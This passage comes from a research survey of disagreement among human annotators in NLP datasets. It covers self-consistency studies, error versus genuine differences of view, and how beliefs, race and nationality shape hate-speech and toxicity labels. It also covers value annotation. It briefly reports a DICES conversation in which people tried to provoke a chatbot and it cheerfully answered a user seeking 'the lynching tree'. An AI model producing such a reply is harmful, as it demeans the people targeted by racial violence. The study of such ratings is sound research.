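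The new annotators' majority label differed from the original one on 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the five original annotators thought a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought the premise left it open. On another pair, about whether someone gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety", the new annotators split 50 to 50.

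Experienced workers got about 92 percent of the check pairs right, so even a clear item is likely to get around eight mistaken votes in a hundred. All seven dissenters on the headphones could have made mistakes, but that error rate can't explain the even split on the parachute.

Even a hundred votes on a comment, one per person, don't show whether each person would give the same answer again. If 70 percent of the votes are "offensive", it may be that 70 percent of people firmly find the comment offensive and the rest firmly don't, or that everyone is torn and would vote "offensive" 70 percent of the time.

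| | Everyone is torn | Everyone is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "offensive" | 70% | 70% |
| Two different people agree | 58% | 58% |
| Three different people all agree | 37% | 37% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 58% | 100% |

Only the last row differs, and a team can't fill it in without asking the same people again.

### Asking the same person twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had sixteen crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. The workers repeated their first answer 74.2 percent of the time. The most consistent worker did so 81.5 percent of the time and the least consistent 67.5 percent, so a few careless workers can't account for the result. An earlier study of hate speech found almost the same average, 74.5 percent.

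These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is stable. Two people gave different answers 33.3 percent of the time, and one person asked twice gave different answers 25.8 percent of the time. If each person's two answers were independent, wavering would explain 25.8 of the 33.3 points, and stable differences between people would explain the other 7.5, or 23 percent of the disagreement. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each task.

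| Task | Two people agree | Same person agrees after two weeks | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| NLI | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora (whether a phrase refers to something) | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

This counts somewhat against the idea that disagreement mostly reflects settled differences of view. Surprisingly, NLI has the largest stable share, though it is supposedly one of the more objective tasks. But the sample is small, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, which are probably the hardest to decide. A quarter is therefore not a general rate of inconsistency. People may also have remembered their first answers, which would hide some inconsistency, or sincerely changed their minds.

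Even a careful annotator who finds a comment borderline may call it offensive one week and not the next. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort items by combining agreement between annotators with each annotator's consistency over time. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagree with themselves too. To test this, two researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship to the agreement scores. However, this was a weak test, because the two researchers agreed little with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task).

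Few teams collect data on how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing publications and found only 56 that report it.

### Asking annotators to check their own labels

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs from ChaosNLI. The annotators could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four read all the labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

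By this definition, 129 of 878 labels were errors, or 14.7 percent. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so a good deal of variation remained. Alpha reached 0.69 when the team instead kept only the labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, because this filter removes minority readings as well as mistakes.

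The two filters can give opposite results. In one item, the premise is that a price for newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reasoning, which two others accepted. Annotators may also have withdrawn a label because someone else's reason persuaded them, in which case the original label was a considered judgement and not a slip. An annotator who misunderstands the task can make a mistake and then approve it on review.

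Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested the assumption that rare labels are mistakes. They ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's hundred workers had chosen them. Of the 100 rarest, 35 were errors. Picking labels at random would have found about 15, so rarity is some evidence of error. But at least one annotator still stood by each of the other 65, so deleting all 100 to clean up the data would have removed more considered judgements than mistakes. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that was also given the reasons, did better, but only 46 of its top 100 were errors.

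Annotators' reasons can also reveal disagreement behind identical labels. In the NLI data that *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) describes, annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13 percent of cases. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares the types of reason in that dataset and in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data. Annotators who reasoned similarly usually chose the same label. This fits the idea that labels differ because people read the text differently, but people may also choose a reason to suit a label they have already picked.

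### Asking researchers to name the cause

A cheaper method is for researchers to read the contested items and judge why people disagreed. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, did this for the unstated links between sentences, such as cause or contrast. Annotators had shown how they understood a link by choosing a connecting word to put between the sentences. The researchers sorted 300 of these labels, three for each of 100 items:

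| Category | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one other annotator | 35% |
| Text open to several readings | 31% |
| Missed cues or complex sentences | 15% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
| Task design | 8% |

One ambiguous text describes a man lowering a window and then mentions heavy rain. An annotator who read only that far linked the two with "although", as if he opened the window despite the rain. Another read the whole passage and took the two events to be simultaneous. The task-design problems included cases where the connecting word for a reasonable answer sounded unnatural in the sentence.

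Only about one in six of the labels that matched nobody else's was an outright error. Including task-design problems, missed cues and complex sentences raises the share to about half. The range is wide even if every item is in the right category, because it is debatable whether an annotator who misses a subtle cue has made a mistake.

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, similarly sorted disagreements about offensive tweets by four causes: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. According to Xu and Jurgens, subjectivity was the most important. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, also concluded that low agreement on offensive language doesn't necessarily come from poor annotation.

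These findings are plausible, but they depend on researchers guessing what annotators were thinking. When two researchers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study sorted offensive-language items into just three categories, their kappa was 0.26. Other researchers might therefore find quite different shares for each cause.

### A model of readings and slips

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the various causes into one statistical model. It describes the label Y that annotator i gives item j on occasion t:

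Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The function f turns the following ingredients into a label:

- μ_j is the reading of the item that annotators share.
- δ_ij is the difference between this annotator's own reading and the shared one.
- β_j is the difficulty of the item for everyone.
- ρ_i is the annotator's general tendencies, such as often missing sarcasm.
- σ_ijt is whatever affects the annotator on that occasion, such as tiredness.

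The sum μ_j + δ_ij is the answer the annotator believes is right, and the other terms affect how reliably they express that belief. If someone doesn't find "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive but marks it offensive because they are distracted, the error comes from their σ. If they mark it offensive because, unlike most people, they do find it offensive, the difference is in δ.

δ_ij stays the same each time annotator i labels item j, while σ_ijt changes. When three people label an item once each, every vote combines one unknown δ with one unknown σ, so the votes can't separate the two. Adding more annotators doesn't help, because each new vote adds two more unknowns. When the same annotator labels the item again, however, δ stays fixed, so any change in the answer must come from σ.

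Chew and colleagues recommend repeated judgements. They also recommend crossed designs, in which the same annotators label the same items, so that a team can distinguish a strict annotator from a difficult batch. Repeating a random sample of items would be enough to estimate how much annotators waver across a whole dataset, but not to diagnose each contested item. Even perfect repeat data can't separate a sincere reading from a misunderstanding that the annotator repeats every time.

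The test of the model used Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, which contain a label and a later review but no second labelling. The two "trials" in part of the analysis are two ways of scoring the same label as right or wrong, so they can't measure changes from one occasion to another.

The data are better suited to studying what determines whether one annotator accepts another's reasoning. In a typical case, the chance of acceptance was about 90 percent. The table gives Chew and colleagues' estimates of how much each factor varies, and the chance of acceptance when that factor is one standard deviation less favourable than average.

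| Factor | Variance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is judging | 1.16 | 77% |
| Which item it is | 0.94 | 78% |
| The particular pair of annotators | 0.23 | 86% |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 | 89% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had individual truths rather than making errors about a shared one. But they say this conclusion requires the variances for the writer and for the pair to be far larger than the variance for the item, and both are smaller. The largest variance mainly reflects that some people accept explanations more readily than others, and it is imprecise because there were only four annotators. A mixture of hard items, strict and lenient judges, and a modest amount of shared perspective fits the numbers better.

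### Is stable disagreement worth keeping?

These studies give some support to teams that discard minority votes. Four in ten of ChaosNLI's applicants failed an easy test, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators withdrew about one label in seven. Plank's definition of human label variation assumes that people usually give their best judgement, which is optimistic for hurried crowd workers. If 8 percent of votes are slips, a majority vote would remove them, but soft labels will show 8 percent dissent on comments that nobody disputes. A model that fits those soft labels well will learn about a minority that doesn't exist.

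Annotators can disagree in a stable, patterned way because of error. The usual argument that such disagreement must be informative assumes that errors are random, but stability rules out only momentary inattention. Yung and colleagues found two annotators who seemed to prefer the answer "no relation". When the researchers read the cases, they found that both often fell back on this answer when a link was hard to work out. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may consistently agree because they use the same shortcut, such as judging NLI pairs by how many words the sentences share. A misread guideline would also produce a stable pattern.

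Unstable answers can also be informative. If everyone is torn about a comment, a 70/30 split in the labels correctly describes how people respond to it, and a calibrated model should predict that split.

Whether stable disagreement is worth keeping depends on whether the annotators were giving their own opinions or applying a written policy. If an annotator gives the same opinion weeks later and still accepts their original reason, it is probably not an error, unless they misread the comment both times. Under a written policy, an annotator may repeat an answer because they misapplied the same rule twice, and the team needs to know their reason to find out.

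Teams can screen out careless workers using test items that have a nearly unanimous answer. Screening people on contested items, or by how well they match everyone else, risks also removing those who consistently hold a minority view. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took this risk when they excluded 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's.

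## Who disagrees about hate speech, toxicity and sexism

When a dataset keeps only the majority label, what it loses depends partly on who disagreed. If most of the dissenters belong to one group or share a set of beliefs, the dataset loses a shared point of view rather than a collection of unrelated opinions. To find out whether the dissenters have something in common, researchers have to ask annotators about themselves as well as about the texts.

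### Beliefs, race and dialect

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. Participants also answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including one on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

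The table shows the correlation, r, between some of these traits and each person's average offensiveness rating for the anti-Black posts. The square of r is the share of the variation in those averages that is associated with the trait.

| Trait | r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | 16% |
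| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being Black rather than White | about 0.10 | 1% |

The last row is converted from a result that Sap and colleagues report as a Cohen's d of 0.30. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

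Beliefs therefore mattered far more than race, though the comparison somewhat overstates their importance. One of the anti-Black posts is a question about why there is no white history month, and the racist-beliefs questionnaire measures similar resentment. People seldom call a post offensive if they agree with it, so the correlation comes partly from measuring the same opinion twice.

The results for AAE are weaker. Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to find AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators would, but the difference was not significant. Racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating the posts as racist. A second study, closer to ordinary annotation, had 173 people label 571 posts, with six people per post. There, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but the annotator's own race again made no difference.

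Such differences could carry over into the tools that developers train on the labels. Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this analysis a pilot.

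### Whose votes match the majority

A group's labels can differ from those of other groups on average and still match the majority label. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured agreement with the majority directly. For datasets of hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same texts.

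Many annotators often disagreed with the majority. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement. Some of them may have been careless.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared groups of annotators in the sentiment data. White annotators' agreement with the majority had an average kappa of 0.42, and Black annotators' had an average of 0.37. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did liberals, moderates and conservatives. The racial gap is small next to the spread of about 0.26 within each group. If kappas follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator matches the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55 percent of the time.

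Even that gap is uncertain. The reported test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once and overstated the result's significance. The texts were also about sentiment rather than hate speech, so the finding is a reason to check whether majority labels on hate speech favour White annotators, but it doesn't show that they do.

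### One conversation and four pools of annotators

Most datasets have too few ratings of each text to compare how different groups rated it. DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, is an exception. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing low-quality work, they had ratings of every conversation from the same 104 annotators in the US, recruited to balance race and age. An annotator's overall answer counted as "unsafe" if they ticked any problem on a list.

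Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, single out one of these conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Nine of the 25 White annotators (36 percent) rated this unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black annotators (70 percent) and 36 of the other 56 (64 percent).

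Of the 104 people, 61 chose "unsafe", so the majority label loses the view that most White annotators held. However, DICES has an unusually balanced pool. In Sap and colleagues' larger sample, 85 percent of participants were White and 13 percent Black. The table shows what would happen if a team drew its annotators from different pools and each group answered at the rates above.

| Pool | Share who say "unsafe" | "Unsafe" wins with 3 votes | "Unsafe" wins with 9 votes |
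|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 36% | 30% | 19% |
| 85% White, 15% Black | 41% | 37% | 29% |
| The DICES pool | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Black only | 70% | 78% | 90% |

A group of nine annotators from the mostly White pool would fail to label the conversation "unsafe" 71 percent of the time, although seven in ten Black annotators consider it unsafe.

The gap between Black and White annotators was 34 percentage points, but the groups are small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60. Homan and colleagues also chose the conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical. When they analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators together, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. For example, East Asian women's odds of rating a conversation unsafe were about half those of White men.

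A single expert can notice more harm than a diverse crowd. Aroyo and colleagues had a safety specialist label each conversation and other specialists check the label. The specialist's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of conversations, nearly all of which the specialist considered unsafe and the crowd considered safe.

### Differences between countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built a dataset called CREHate to compare annotations from five English-speaking countries: Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US. It has 1,580 posts and 1,061 annotators. Each post received five votes from each country, and the majority vote became that country's label for the post.

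All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2 percent of posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 percent of posts on average, from 74.0 percent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 percent for Australia and the UK. These figures don't by themselves show large cultural differences, because each country's label is the majority of only five votes, and two groups of five from the same country would also disagree fairly often.

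To check for this, Lee and colleagues pooled all 25 votes for each post, drew two random groups of five and compared their majority labels, repeating the process 100,000 times. Pairs of countries agreed less often than pairs of random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it is small in practical terms. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation is at most about one percentage point. The average pair of countries disagreed on 21 percent of posts, so the random groups must have disagreed on at least about 19 percent. Nationality thus accounts for two or three of the 21 points, and the rest would also occur between groups of mixed nationality.

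Agreement varied somewhat between pairs of countries. Australia and the UK agreed more than random groups did, and Singapore and South Africa agreed about seven points less. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, but some of that could come from who signs up to the crowdsourcing platform used there. Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through one platform, Americans through a second and everyone else through a third.

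D3CODE, a dataset of comments rated for toxicity, covers more countries and also records people's moral values and social class. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used 4,402 of its comments, with ratings from 4,309 people and about 32 ratings per comment. They split the annotators into two random halves and analysed each separately to see which findings would hold up with new people. Only about half did. The importance a person gives to protecting the vulnerable was the only trait with a clear effect of its own in both halves; no country had one. Egyptian annotators seemed to respond differently to abusive words in the first half but not in the second, so a team that had recruited only the first half, about 2,000 people, might have reported a cultural difference that the second half would not have confirmed.

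### Estimating the view of the group under attack

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that annotators should not all count equally, and that the people a statement targets deserve special attention. These people would suffer most of the harm. They also usually have the most experience with it, so they are more likely to recognise a coded insult. But they may be a small fraction of the annotators, or absent from the few who saw a particular comment.

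Fleisig and colleagues try to fill this gap by prediction:

1. One model reads the comment and names the group or groups it targets.
2. A search through the annotators' profiles finds those who belong to any of these groups.
3. A second model predicts the rating that each of these people would give, from the comment and a written description of the person. The description covers demographics and answers to questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem.
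4. If the predicted ratings differ from the majority's, the comment can go to a human moderator or to more annotators from the group.

Jury learning, a related method, leaves the choice of whose predicted opinions count to a person.

The second model was trained on about 100,000 comments, each with five ratings from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The table compares its average error with that of a model whose only input was the text.

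| Prediction | Text only | With annotator profiles |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| One target-group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating of target-group members | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Average rating of target-group members who found the comment offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The last row matters most for moderation, because a moderator wants to know when a group finds something offensive. An error of 0.80 is most of the distance between two neighbouring points on the scale. Predictions with that much error may be good enough to decide which comments deserve a second look, but not to replace the group's own votes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend the same, warning that predicted opinions could become a form of tokenism or treat a group as if all its members thought alike.

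The argument for consulting targeted groups holds even when their members disagree. A comment that divides them may need more care than one that bothers none of them. The model also predicts the spread of their ratings. The argument is less helpful when a comment sets two groups against each other, for example by accusing one of attacking the other, because both can claim to be its target.

### Why averages predict individuals poorly

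The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of its individual members. Conservatives in Sap and colleagues' second study rated AAE posts as more offensive on average, but many individual conservatives presumably did not.

In their first study, Black participants' ratings averaged 0.26 points higher than White participants' ratings, while ratings within each group typically varied by about 0.86 points. The difference is real, but race only weakly predicts an individual's rating. Given one Black and one White participant, someone who always guessed that the Black participant gave the higher rating would be right about 58 percent of the time. Surveying ten thousand people would measure the gap more precisely but would not improve the guess, because ratings within each group would vary just as much.

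Even small gaps between groups can make majority labels depend on who is in the annotator pool, though group membership barely helps predict any one annotator's vote. Suppose that 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another would call a comment offensive. A guess based on an annotator's group would be right only 55 percent of the time. But with nine votes, "offensive" wins 62 percent of the time if all the annotators come from the first group and 38 percent if they all come from the second. With 101 votes, the figures are about 84 and 16 percent.

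Some studies find no group difference. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four language tasks. These tasks were fairly general, and a gender difference would be more likely on texts about gender.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, drawn from the same data that Fleisig and colleagues used. They started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to these groups at random.

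The real groups did no better than the random ones. On women's labels, for example, macro F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. (Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally.) None of the differences was significant. This is partly to be expected, because the model was already trained on a number of labels from each person. If an annotator's group affects how they label, their past labels already reflect much of that effect.

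### Profiles as fingerprints

Demographics would be more useful for predicting the labels of people who are not in the model's training data. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this on five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the chatbot conversations from DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the individual labels of 2,614 people. One version of the model received only the text. A second also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary number that identified the annotator.

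When the test set had new texts but annotators from the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions a little and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID number alone. When the annotators were new, demographics made almost no difference. The model had apparently learned little about how groups such as older women label, since that knowledge would have improved its predictions for new annotators in those groups.

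Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the improvement on familiar annotators was largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. There was no consistent improvement for people with common profiles. The model can use a rare profile to identify a particular person and apply what it has learned about how that person labels.

This may explain part of Fleisig and colleagues' success. They report that fewer than 9 percent of the distinct profiles in their data belonged to more than one annotator, and they split the data by comment, so the same people probably appeared in both training and testing. Adding a single demographic trait did not help their model. Its average error was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.88 with race added and 1.0 with gender added.

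But fingerprints can't explain all their results. A model given only three answers from each person (their race, which social media they used and whether they considered toxic posts a problem) had an error of 0.79, the same as with a full set of demographics. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, so the model couldn't have been identifying individuals. Two of the three answers concern habits and opinions, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs matter more than race. The same seems to hold for sexism. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study of sexism and misogyny by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

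Adding annotator ID numbers made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions worse, but Orlikowski and colleagues found the opposite. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their model handled descriptions in words better than arbitrary numbers. Neither team has tested this explanation directly.

### When a trait matters only for some texts

An annotator's group may have little effect across a whole dataset but a large effect on a few texts. On the lynching conversation, guessing that all 48 Black and White annotators would answer "unsafe" would be right for 25 of them. Guessing "unsafe" only for the Black annotators would be right for 32. An effect like this would be hard to see in an average over hundreds of conversations that have nothing to do with race.

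Maurer and colleagues looked for such combinations by modelling each rating using the annotator's traits, measurable features of the text (such as how many slurs it contains) and pairings of the two. Their model also gave every annotator and every text its own baseline. The annotator baselines were important in POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, because each person rated about 50 comments. Without a baseline for each person, a model treats 50 ratings from one unusually strict man as 50 separate pieces of evidence that men are strict. The paper that introduced POPQUORN had reported effects of annotators' traits, but Maurer and colleagues found none once they added the baselines.

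The table counts the effects that remained clear in their analyses of POPQUORN and of another dataset, Measuring Hate Speech.

| Type of effect | POPQUORN (262 annotators) | Measuring Hate Speech (1,385 annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature alone | 5 | 11 |
| Annotator trait alone | 0 | 0 |
| Two annotator traits together | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator trait with text feature | 2 | 3 |

In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In Measuring Hate Speech, older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, while older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and show almost no difference between older and younger people.

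One of the clear effects arose from which posts annotators happened to receive. Hindu annotators received more posts full of slang and misspellings, and tended to rate them as not hateful. Only the effect of negative words appeared in both datasets. It is therefore plausible that specific combinations of annotator trait and text affect ratings, but each effect needs to be confirmed on new data before anyone relies on it.

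The method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so the zeros in the table mean that no trait had a clear effect of its own, though small effects may exist. In part of a third dataset, the only traits with consistent effects were whether the annotator was fine with seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both are further judgements of the same comment, so it is unsurprising that they are related to the toxicity rating.

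### What small pools cannot show

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, conclude that age and personality substantially influenced how people labeled hate speech. They asked 170 people to judge posts on a long list of statements, such as "This post encourages violence", and grouped the answers into five dimensions. But the study used only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, and only 27 participants were outside the youngest age group.

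Their conclusion about age also goes further than their result. They tested in stages whether the same model of the answers fitted younger and older people. The questions related to the five dimensions in much the same way in both groups. The groups differed significantly only in the variation in answers that the five dimensions don't explain. That could mean that one group answered less consistently, but it does not show that older people judge hate speech more harshly or more leniently.

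Having a few people label many texts can reveal a great deal about their own standards, but it does not make them more representative of their group. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous annotators were particularly sensitive to severe harm in conversations, but their study included only ten Indigenous annotators. If five out of ten people call a comment offensive, the share in the population they come from could reasonably be anything from 24 to 76 percent, and having the same ten people label more comments does not remove that uncertainty.

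Large datasets can also have too few annotators from small groups to give stable results. Only 23 of the 5,002 annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study described themselves as non-binary, and the model's score on their labels typically varied by six or seven points between runs. For men and women, it varied by about one point or less.

Removing careless annotators can also change who is represented. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 annotators for low-quality work, including 6 of the 29 Black annotators and none of the 22 Latine annotators. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but teams should report such differences so that others can check for a pattern.

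Even a large pool of annotators represents only the people who could have been recruited for it. Most of these comparisons used annotators in the US, and nearly all used English texts (the Arabic sexism dataset MuDAS is an exception). Crowd workers also differ from other people in their communities in ways that questions about age, race and gender do not capture.

### What it costs to ask the people targeted

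A team that wants the views of a targeted group has to show people in that group abuse about themselves. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comments attacking a group that makes up 10 of the team's 100 annotators, and each comment gets five votes. If the team assigns comments at random, each annotator reads about 50. If it requires three of the five votes to come from the targeted group, each annotator in that group reads 300 and everyone else reads about 22.

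Sap and colleagues note that content moderation can cause moderators significant psychological harm. Annotators plausibly face the same risk, since they read similar material, usually without the support an employer might offer. The risk would be greatest for the people the extra votes are supposed to help.

Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves to a project. The detailed profiles that make a model's predictions accurate could also let someone work out who an annotator is. Their three-question version reduces this risk because many people give the same three answers, but it still asks about race.

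Predicting disagreement could reduce how much abuse people have to read. If the team in the example asked for the three extra perspectives only on the 200 comments where a model predicted that the group would disagree with the majority, and assigned the rest at random, each member would read about 100 comments instead of 300. This reduction depends on the model correctly identifying whom a comment attacks. When Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand, their model had identified all the right groups for 58 and none of them for 19.

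## Disagreement in labelling values and emotions

Annotators of hate speech usually choose between two labels, while datasets of values and emotions offer ten, nineteen or twenty-eight, several of which may fit the same text.

Many value datasets use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a goal that applies across situations and guides a person's life. The original version, from 1992, drew on questionnaires from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries and has ten values. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, summarise them like this:

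| Value | Motive |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success through competence |
| Power | Status and control |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Restraint under social norms |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to you |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and nature |

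Schwartz arranges the values in a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are based on similar motives, while opposites, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. A 2012 revision divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, so the boundaries between values are partly arbitrary in both versions. Two annotators can therefore interpret a text the same way and still label it with different neighbouring values.

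The theory describes the values people hold, but annotators have to decide which values a text expresses. They might think about the writer's motives or about the people in the story. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post about an American football player who publicly thanks his fourth-grade teacher. Two annotators labelled it differently, though neither misread it. One focused on the thanks and saw caring and dependability, while the other thought the post was about the player's success and saw achievement.

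### Nineteen values in one post

Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 people in the US. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to remove incomprehensible posts and find some likely to express each of the 19 values. They then recruited 1,079 annotators in the US, who each rated 30 posts on how strongly they expressed each value, from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six annotators per post. The annotators had practised on four clear examples, and anyone who got fewer than two of four test posts right could not continue.

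An annotator's ratings rank the 19 values from most to least expressed. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| One annotator's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another annotator | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other annotators | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
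| The trained model plus 25 answers from the annotator | 0.334 |

These correlations understate agreement. Suppose one annotator sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring. They agree that the other 17 values are absent, but their correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. If neither sees any value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the average excludes the pair. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the individual correlations.

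The ratings also show substantial disagreement. On average, an annotator's rating was 1.1 points away from the average of the others. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4, largely because annotators rarely saw personal security in any post and so agreed on a rating of zero.

For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security, how much annotators cared about the value predicted whether they saw it in posts. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about one such result in 19 tests. Republicans were also more likely to see six of the values, including hedonism and humility. Careless labelling wouldn't correlate with annotators' own values, so at least some of the disagreement reflects real differences between them. That part may be small, because a sample this large can detect weak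 effects. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto posts, but people who care about achievement may instead be quicker to notice it.

### What 25 extra answers add

The bottom row of the table comes from a model that adjusts its predictions to each annotator. To choose the 25 questions, Epstein and colleagues first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts for all 19 values. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how these people's ratings differed. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86 percent of the variation. For each pattern, the team wrote a question about the post and value that together represented it most strongly, such as how far a certain post reflects tradition. All 1,079 annotators answered these questions. For each value, the team then used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to combine the answers with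 the trained GPT-4o's predictions.

Adding people's personal answers raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, a gain of 14 percent. Epstein and colleagues emphasise a 66 percent improvement, but their baseline is the agreement between two annotators. About 70 percent of that improvement came from training GPT-4o on other people's ratings, before the model used personal answers.

Even the 14 percent may overstate how much the answers would help with a new user. The test posts were new, but the annotators who rated them were also in the training data. Twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale nearly identify a person, so the model could have learned some annotators' habits from their ratings of other posts, as Orlikowski and colleagues' models did with rare demographic profiles. The random forests also learned from 3,000 posts, while GPT-4o's extra training used only 600. The team would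 need to test the model on annotators who weren't in the training data to find out what the answers themselves contribute.

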